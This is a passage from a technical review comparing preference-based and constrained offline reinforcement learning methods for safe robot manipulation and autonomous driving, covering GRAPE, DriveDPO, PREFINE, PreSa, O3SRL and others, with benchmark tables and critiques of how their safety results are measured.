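The safety version collided less and succeeded more often than the original model in both settings. These results don't rule out a trade-off between safety and task success, because the original model failed about two thirds of its real-arm tasks and so had room to improve on both. The score also rewarded both, so the preferred trajectory in a typical pair probably completed the task and the rejected one failed. Training on such pairs teaches the model to complete tasks as well as to act safely.

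The two versions of GRAPE show a trade-off between safety and task success. On the real arm, emphasising safety lowered the collision rate by another 8.8 percentage points, but also lowered the success rate by 4.2 points. In simulation, it lowered the collision rate by 13.5 points and the success rate by 5.5. The safety-focused version was also slower, taking 11% more steps on the real arm than the version trained for task completion.

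Training for task completion alone accounts for more than 60% of the reduction in collisions on real arms, but only about a third of the reduction in simulation. Policies that complete more tasks are not always safer. In Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests, five policies had success rates from 43% to 82%, but about half of each policy's episodes were safe.

The real-robot results are encouraging but rough. Zhang and colleagues report the collision rates without trial counts or error margins, and the safety version still collided in about 30% of cases. In their main real-arm experiment, with ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for direct preference optimisation (DPO) applied to individual steps and 32.3% for supervised fine-tuning. Comparing whole trajectories therefore seems to work better than comparing steps, at least for completing tasks.

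Later work has not settled whether this kind of training is the best choice. Liu, Gao and colleagues tried GRAPE's trajectory loss on a simulated pick-and-place task and found that proximal policy optimisation did better on task success, though they did not measure safety. They ranked trajectories by a sparse reward for completing stages, without GRAPE's richer costs, and suspect that this made good and bad attempts hard to tell apart.

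*NORA-1.5* (2025) supports GRAPE's use of more than one kind of reward. It applies DPO to a similar model, using rewards from a world model and from the recorded actions. On a real robot, the trained model needed an average of 7.0 short bursts of actions to grasp an object, compared with 9.7 before, and was less likely to pick up the wrong one. But on a simulated task where the robot had to avoid obstacles, a reward based only on reaching the goal was apparently inadequate because it ignored the obstacles.

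### Pairs in which both attempts succeed

Pairs of attempts that differ in safety but not in success give a cleaner test of the trade-off. Fan and colleagues collected such pairs using $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model made 1,600 attempts at ten simulated tabletop tasks and succeeded in 1,577, but 202 of these successes were unsafe. Almost all the violations involved pushing another object more than 5 millimetres. Fan and colleagues formed 607 pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe success that began from the same state. They determined which attempt was safe by applying fixed rules to the simulator's data, without human or AI judges.

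The model generates ten actions at a time by flow matching, which refines random noise into actions. Fan and colleagues used the model's error in reproducing the recorded actions in place of a negative log-probability. Their loss combines DPO, with $\beta=200$, and an imitation term on the safe attempt, weighted by 20. At the first update, safe attempts therefore have a weight of $200/2+20=120$ and unsafe ones −100. The ratio is 1.2 to 1, compared with at least 11 to 1 in PREFINE, so preferences influence training much more here. In preliminary runs with $\beta$ at 500 or 1,000, the errors rose on both safe and unsafe attempts, which resembles DPO's known tendency to make both answers less probable.

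Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policy by imitation alone, the comparison missing from the PREFINE experiments. They tested all the models on the same 200 closed-loop episodes.

| Training | Safe episodes (%) | Successful episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 99.5 |
| Imitation of random successes | 84.0 | 99.0 |
| Imitation of random safe successes | 86.0 | 99.0 |
| Imitation of safe successes, mostly from the two least safe tasks | 88.0 | 99.5 |
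| DPO, pairs drawn uniformly | 87.5 | 98.5 |
| DPO, pairs balanced across tasks (mean of three runs) | 90.8 | 98.7 |

The best version of DPO made the policy safer and reduced success by less than one percentage point on average. Both attempts in every pair succeeded, so the gain in safety is unlikely to come from general improvement at the task. This is better evidence than GRAPE's that preferences can improve safety with little loss of task success, although moving an object by a few millimetres is a mild violation that the robot can often avoid while still completing the task.

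The evidence that DPO beats imitation is weaker. The three DPO runs were safe in 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% of episodes. The worst of them beat the best imitation method, which Fan and colleagues ran once, by one episode out of 200. The DPO version with uniformly drawn pairs did slightly worse than that imitation method. It also trained for half as many steps as the balanced version, so balancing the tasks may not explain the whole difference between the two versions.

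Imitation may depend heavily on what the demonstrations contain. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on demonstrations without obstacles learned the tasks but still collided often. When the demonstrations came from the benchmark itself, using 500 per task instead of 50 raised success and reduced collisions, as training with GRAPE also did.

Some competing methods use explicit safety costs instead of preferences. SafeVLA trains vision-language-action models with constrained reinforcement learning. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the usual Lagrange multiplier with a method that learns from which states the robot can still stay safe. It maximises reward in those states and switches to recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, it reduced safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the future safety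 costs of an action, which neither SafeVLA nor GRAPE does.

GRAPE is the only one of these preference studies to report collisions on a physical arm before and after training. Fan and colleagues ran a small physical test with a low-cost arm, but only to measure safety. The robot completed 26 of 40 attempts, and in four of the 26 it dropped the object or let it slip before the intended release. *ManiGuard* (2026) scores a physical Franka arm with the same safety rules as in simulation, which could make later comparisons easier.

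### DriveDPO: choosing among 8,192 plans

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies DPO to a driving policy that reads cameras and a laser scanner. It turns continuous control into a choice among 8,192 candidate plans, each a path for the next four seconds, obtained by clustering recorded human driving. The policy assigns a probability to each plan. All the plans start from the same traffic scene, so DPO's normalising terms cancel.

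A simulator runs each plan and computes a score from fixed rules:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures how well the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC how well it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC how well the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C comfort. All five run from 0 to 1. Shang and colleagues call the combined result a safety score, but progress carries five twelfths of the weight in brackets.

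Suppose a lorry brakes ahead and the car has three comfortable plans. Braking early makes progress of 0.6 and passes every safety check, so it scores 0.83. Braking late makes progress of 0.9 but fails the time-to-collision check completely, so it scores 0.54. A plan that hits the lorry scores 0, however much progress it makes.

The first stage of training also rewards plans that resemble what the human driver did. The policy learns to match target probabilities proportional to

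$$\text{Sim}^{0.1}\times\text{PDMS},$$

where Sim shrinks as a plan gets further from the human's path. The small exponent gives similarity much less influence than the rules. A plan that is a tenth as similar loses only about a fifth of its target probability.

In the second stage, Shang and colleagues sample 1,024 plans from the policy and form a preference pair. The winner is the plan with the highest combined score. The loser is the plan closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, because using the lowest-scoring plan would make the comparison too easy. DPO therefore trains the policy mainly against dangerous plans that look like normal driving. In the lorry example, only the crash qualifies as a loser, because braking late scores 0.54.

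Rules and a recorded human drive therefore determine the preferences, without anyone comparing two plans as people did in PreSa's small highway study. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't capture every risk and that suitable simulators are scarce.

### Safety and progress in the driving tests

The main test uses NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 recorded test scenes. The table gives average scores out of 100 for different versions of the policy.

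| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both, without DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO against the lowest-scoring plan | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO against the unsafe plan nearest the winner | 98.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
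| Both, then DPO against the unsafe plan nearest the human's path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The final version raised the collision score from 97.9 to 98.5, closing more than a quarter of the gap to 100, and progress rose slightly from 84.0 to 84.3. As with GRAPE, the pairs reward both safety and progress, because the winner scores well on both while most losers crash or leave the road. Such pairs can correct plans that are bad in every respect, but they don't show how much progress a safe driver would have to give up to become even safer.

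Other rows do show a conflict between progress and safety. The policy trained only on the rules made the most progress, but it had the worst scores for collisions and time to collision. Adding human similarity improved these scores by 2.6 and 4.9 points but reduced progress by 1.9. DPO against the lowest-scoring plan also made the car safer and slightly slower.

The choice of losing trajectory seems to matter. The two more careful choices improve on the simple one by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Shang and colleagues give these gains as 0.9 and 1.2, but those are the gains over training without DPO. The second stage also adds ten epochs of training with the first-stage loss still applied. Running that loss alone for ten more epochs would show how much of the improvement comes from the preferences.

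In NAVSIM, the policy makes a single plan for each scene and other road users don't react to it, so the test is not closed-loop and small mistakes cannot compound.

Shang and colleagues also ran the policy on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator with 220 short routes. The policy completed 30.62% of them without a traffic violation, compared with 30.00% for the best competing method, a difference of little more than one route. Its comfort score was 26.79, well below the highest competing score of 46.01. They did not test a version without DPO on Bench2Drive, so these results cannot show whether preference training made the car safer or changed how many routes it finished.

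*TakeAD* (2025) uses preference training to improve closed-loop driving, with data from moments when an expert took over from the driving policy. It alternates between imitating the expert and training with a variant of DPO that has no reference policy. In the DPO step, the expert's action is preferred over one from the policy's latest predictions, much as in PREFINE's treatment of safe trajectories. A takeover also marks when the driving became unacceptable, so training doesn't have to penalize every action in the drive for one dangerous moment.

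## The methods compared on the same control tasks

The robot-arm and driving studies each use their own tasks and safety measures, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of the smaller controllers. PREFINE and PreSa are easier to compare because they share 12 DSRL tasks, but the two methods start from very different inputs, as do the methods they are tested against.

### What each method needs

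| Method | What the designer must supply | Where cost enters | What moves the balance between reward and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-only cloning | A safe-or-unsafe label on each trajectory | Choice of data | The cost threshold behind the labels |
| Certified Safety Curation | Safety comparisons of segments and 200 trajectory labels | Choice of data | The tolerated share of unsafe trajectories |
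| PREFINE | A trained controller and trajectories sorted by safety | Choice of data and loss | The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ |
| TraC | The total return and cost of each trajectory | Choice of data and loss | The split into desirable and undesirable trajectories, and their weights |
| OSIL | 50 unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled set | Learned cost in the loss | The base weight $\bar\mu$ |
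| PreSa | Reward comparisons and a safety label on each segment | Constraint on how well the policy classifies segments | The required level $\delta$ |
| PbCRL | Safety comparisons and labels, a reward function and new runs in a simulator | Constraint on a learned cost | The width of the dead zone |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | The true reward and cost of every step | Input to the policy | The requested return and cost |

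PREFINE is the only method in the table that needs a competent controller to start from. PreSa and TraC also use a reference policy, but they clone it from the recordings, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. PbCRL is the only method that has to run policies before they are fully trained.

PREFINE uses 120 labelled trajectories, while PreSa uses 10,000 pairs, which take 30,000 judgements. This comparison understates the labelling PREFINE would need in practice, because Verma and colleagues picked those 120 from a whole dataset with known returns and costs. A designer without those returns and costs would have to judge many more than 120 recordings to find 100 that are both safe and fast.

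Only the transformer has a setting expressed as a number of violations. A designer who will accept 20 violations can set it to 20, although the policy may not meet that target. The values of $\lambda$, $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\bar\mu$ do not correspond to any number of violations, so the designer has to find them by trial and error. This can mean running unsafe policies, and the main argument for these methods is that they never do so.

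### Twelve shared tasks

The Constrained Decision Transformer is the strongest baseline in the PreSa paper. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network that takes as input the most recent states and actions, along with two running totals, the return still to be earned and the cost still to come. It learns to copy the action that came next in the recording. At deployment, the designer sets the two totals, and the network produces actions like those in recordings with similar totals.

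The table gives normalised reward and cost. The first two columns of results come from Verma and colleagues, and the other three from Gong and colleagues.

| Task | PREFINE | Clone of 100 safe trajectories | PreSa | Clone of all safe trajectories | Constrained Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.93 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 4.23 | 0.75 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.39 |
| Half cheetah | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.57 / 4.10 | 0.71 / 4.11 | 0.88 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
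| Hopper | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 5.22 | 0.42 / 5.89 | 0.36 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.61 |
| Swimmer | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 4.83 | 0.39 / 1.96 | 0.51 / 1.07 | 0.66 / 0.96 |
| Walker | 0.75 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 3.21 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.78 / 0.06 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 1.21 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 1.12 |
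| BallCircle | 0.71 / 0.35 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 1.07 |
| BallRun | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.32 / 0.97 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.46 | 0.39 / 1.16 |
| CarCircle | 0.54 / 1.23 | 0.77 / 1.17 | 0.08 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.95 |
| CarRun | 0.93 / 0.38 | 0.86 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.65 |
| DroneRun | 0.57 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
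| Mean | 0.65 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 2.14 | 0.44 / 1.21 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Safe tasks | 11 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Neither paper reports these means, which come from the task-by-task results. The two halves of the table measure different things, so the bottom rows don't establish that PREFINE is best for safety and the transformer best for reward.

To begin with, the two papers use different thresholds. A robot with 20 violations per episode averages 0.52 over Verma and colleagues' stated thresholds, but 1.17 over those that Gong and colleagues used in Bullet Safety Gym, where it would count as unsafe. (Verma and colleagues may not have used their stated thresholds in Bullet Safety Gym, which makes those five rows even harder to compare.)

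PREFINE fine-tunes a variational autoencoder that first learned to copy high-return recordings, while PreSa fine-tunes a simpler network that first learned to copy all the recorded segments. Both teams tuned their own method for each simulator. Gong and colleagues' averages for the clone are identical to those Liu and colleagues published with the benchmark, so Gong's team probably reused them instead of training the clone again.

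The means also don't show how the violations are distributed. PreSa's mean cost of 1.21 comes mostly from the hopper and the half cheetah; without them it would be 0.45. The transformer's four violations are all small, between 7% and 21% over the limit, roughly as expected from a method that tries to use the whole cost allowance. Counting an unsafe policy's reward as zero lowers the transformer's mean reward from 0.73 to 0.52, below PREFINE's 0.60. Whether PREFINE or the transformer did better therefore depends on how much a 10% overshoot matters in the application.

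### Can preferences beat plain cloning?

Every preference method should be tested against cloning the safe trajectories, which needs one label per trajectory and no new theory. If a method that uses comparisons, reference policies and multipliers cannot beat this baseline, its added complexity isn't justified.

PreSa does not pass on these 12 tasks. The policy cloned from all safe trajectories was safe on one more task than PreSa and earned more reward on average. On the eight tasks where both were safe, its average reward was 0.56, compared with 0.45 for PreSa.

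This is a hard test for PreSa, because the clone is trained on whole trajectories known to stay under the true threshold, while PreSa's only safety information is labels on short segments. Gong and colleagues also cloned only the segments labelled safe, which is a closer comparison. On the 12 tasks, that clone scored 0.55 in reward and 1.34 in cost and was safe on seven. Across all 38 DSRL tasks, it was safe on 21, compared with 31 for PreSa. With the same safety labels, PreSa produces safe policies much more often, though it also uses reward comparisons.

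PreSa's best results are in driving, which is not among the shared tasks because PREFINE's experiments did not include it. PreSa was safe on all nine MetaDrive driving tasks, with an average reward of 0.32. The policy cloned from safe drives averaged 0.18 and was safe on eight tasks, while the policy cloned from safe segments was safe on all nine but averaged only 0.10.

PREFINE easily beats the clone in its own paper on the running tasks, but that clone is suspiciously weak. On the half cheetah, the clone broke the speed limit on about 157 steps per episode, compared with about 19 for the clone of all safe trajectories in the other paper. The difference in thresholds therefore can't explain the gap.

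One possible reason is a shortage of data, since 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps may not be enough to copy a gait. But 100 trajectories were enough in Bullet Safety Gym, where the small clone got more reward than the large one on four of the five tasks. On DroneRun it did better on both measures, with 0.55 in reward and 0.01 in cost against the large clone's 0.28 and 0.74. A shortage of data would therefore explain the result only if runners are harder to copy than balls, cars and drones, which is plausible but untested.

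The choice of trajectories may also matter. Verma and colleagues took theirs from the high-return part of the safe set, so the clone copied robots that ran close to the limit, where a small error becomes a violation. This would explain a clone that runs slightly too fast, but not one that breaks the limit on 157 steps and still earns much less reward than the trajectories it copied. It seems more likely that the clone surged and stalled.

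The network and the length of training may also explain the difference. If the clone trained for as long as PREFINE did, with 500,000 batches of 256 actions, it saw every recorded action about 1,280 times and could have memorised them. Training Verma and colleagues' network on all the safe trajectories, and the benchmark's network on Verma and colleagues' 100, would separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Until somebody does this, the size of PREFINE's advantage over cloning on the runners is uncertain.

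PREFINE probably has some advantage over cloning. It earned more reward than the stronger clone on eight of the 12 tasks and had a lower mean cost. The comparison somewhat overstates this advantage, because the stronger clone copied slow trajectories along with fast ones, and dropping the slow ones might close part of the gap.

### What methods with true costs achieve

When the true costs are available, newer methods set a higher standard than the Constrained Decision Transformer.

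Chemingui and colleagues built O3SRL for strict thresholds, at which the usual Lagrange multiplier tends to become unstable. Instead of letting the multiplier drift, O3SRL keeps a short list of fixed values between 0 and 5 and treats the choice among them as a gambling problem:

1. Draw a multiplier $\lambda$ from the list.
2. Train the policy for ten steps on a reward that subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost in excess of the allowance.
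3. Estimate how well the policy scores under that multiplier. The worse the score, the more often the algorithm will draw that multiplier in future.

While the policy breaks the limit, the high multipliers give the worst scores, so they come up more often and push the cost down. Once the policy is well within the limit, the low multipliers come up more often instead. The method needs no separate procedure to estimate the policy's cost. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies from training approaches the best achievable balance if the underlying algorithm learns well in every round. The version they tested takes shortcuts and keeps only the last policy.

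The table gives means over the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, calculated from the results of tests with a threshold of 5. The FISOR method aims for no violations.

| Method | Reward / cost | Safe tasks (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of safe trajectories | 0.46 / 2.03 | 1 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.61 / 2.07 | 2 |
| FISOR | 0.37 / 0.54 | 6 |
| O3SRL | 0.51 / 0.16 | 8 |

Safe-only cloning, which did well above, does very badly here, though it was safe on six of these eight tasks under Gong and colleagues' looser thresholds. A clone that takes six unsafe steps per episode easily passes at a threshold of 20 but fails at 5, and a strict threshold also leaves fewer safe trajectories to copy. Preference methods that rely on imitating safe recordings may well have the same weakness, but neither PREFINE nor PreSa has been tested this way.

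The closest comparison is with PreSa at a threshold of 10. On BallCircle, PreSa's reward was 0.14, while O3SRL's was 0.62 under a limit of 5, and both had almost no violations. PreSa's reward was also lower on BallRun (0.18 against 0.25) and DroneRun (0.15 against 0.32). On DroneCircle, PreSa's reward was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.49), but it had about 13 violations per episode, compared with one for O3SRL.

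With true costs, the threshold also controls how the policy behaves. When Chemingui and colleagues raised it from 5 to 40 on DroneCircle, violations rose from about one to 34 per episode and reward rose from 0.49 to 0.65. The drone trained with PreSa behaved almost identically at every threshold.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives safety stricter priority by first training a policy to minimise cost, then adjusting the same policy to raise reward while a multiplier penalises cost. Both phases use weighted cloning, and the first gives a recorded action more weight if it leads to less cost than usual in that state. A second version ranks several costs, so that a car learns first to avoid collisions, then to follow traffic rules, and then to drive comfortably. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better performance than constrained baselines on a selection of DSRL tasks.

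They also prove a bound on how far the expected cost of the first-phase policy can exceed the threshold. But the designer would deploy the second-phase policy, and they bound only its reward, not its cost. The suggested implementation also updates the second phase's multiplier from the average cost of a random batch of recordings instead of the policy's own cost. If the recordings are mostly unsafe, the multiplier would keep rising however safe the policy had become.

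The newest of these methods is QPT, which Hu and colleagues released at the end of September 2026. It adds learned estimates of future reward and future cost to the transformer. Training favours actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. At deployment, QPT discards candidate actions whose predicted cost exceeds the threshold, then picks the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. The designer can therefore change the threshold without retraining. Hu and colleagues report that QPT consistently outperformed strong baselines across the 38 DSRL tasks.

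QPT trains two networks for each estimate and, in the published formulas, uses the lower of the two predictions. This is a standard precaution against overestimating reward, but it looks risky for cost, because an action can pass the filter when the lower prediction underestimates its cost.

### What average cost misses

All of these scores are averages, usually over episodes, random seeds and thresholds. On DroneRun, the benchmark counts O3SRL as safe because its mean cost is 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Since costs cannot be negative, the only three values that fit these figures are roughly 0, 0 and 2.04. Two of the trained drones therefore had almost no cost, while the third had about twice the allowed cost. Someone who trained a single drone this way would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the unsafe one.

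Rare failures within one policy are even harder to see. Suppose a controller causes a serious accident in one episode out of 100. Chemingui and colleagues tested each method for 60 episodes per task, so the chance of seeing no accident would be 55%. With Verma and colleagues' 100 episodes, it would be 37%. It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, at a rate of one in 100, episodes with a cost of 500 would add only 5 to the average.

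Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of episodes, would show such failures, but neither Verma and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report it for their finished policies. Requiring it in a benchmark would be more useful for safety than reporting normalised reward to another decimal place. In tasks where each unsafe step costs 1, it would still not distinguish a scrape from a crash, because the cost function gives both the same score per step.

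The tests also take place in the same simulators that produced the recordings, whereas a real robot has to cope with worn joints, heavier loads and wet floors. Yang and colleagues' bound shows the difficulty, because it depends on how much more often the new policy visits a situation than the recordings do. When that ratio quadruples, the allowance for extra cost doubles. The bound no longer applies if the robot reaches situations that nobody recorded, and it assumes that actions have the same effects as before. Certifying the training data doesn't help when those effects change, since the certificate covers only the recordings.

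When most segments are unsafe, even a low rate of labelling errors can put many unsafe segments in the safe set. In the BallRun data with a threshold of 20, Gong and colleagues' program labelled 5,194 segments safe and 14,806 unsafe. If a rater gets a random 10% wrong, about 1,480 unsafe segments join the safe set and only 520 safe ones leave it, so nearly a quarter of the "safe" segments are unsafe. In their experiments, this error rate raised the cost of the policy cloned from safe segments from 1.13 to 3.98, while PreSa's rose only from 0.09 to 0.37. Resistance to wrong labels may be a better argument for PreSa than its scores with perfect ones, although the cloning results are erratic, since the same error rate made the clone ten times safer on DroneRun.

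Researchers can measure this damage because the simulator computes the true cost. In a project that needs preferences, the true cost is unknown. If the raters consistently overlook a certain kind of close pass, the policy learns to allow it, and evaluators with the same blind spot will score the policy as safe.
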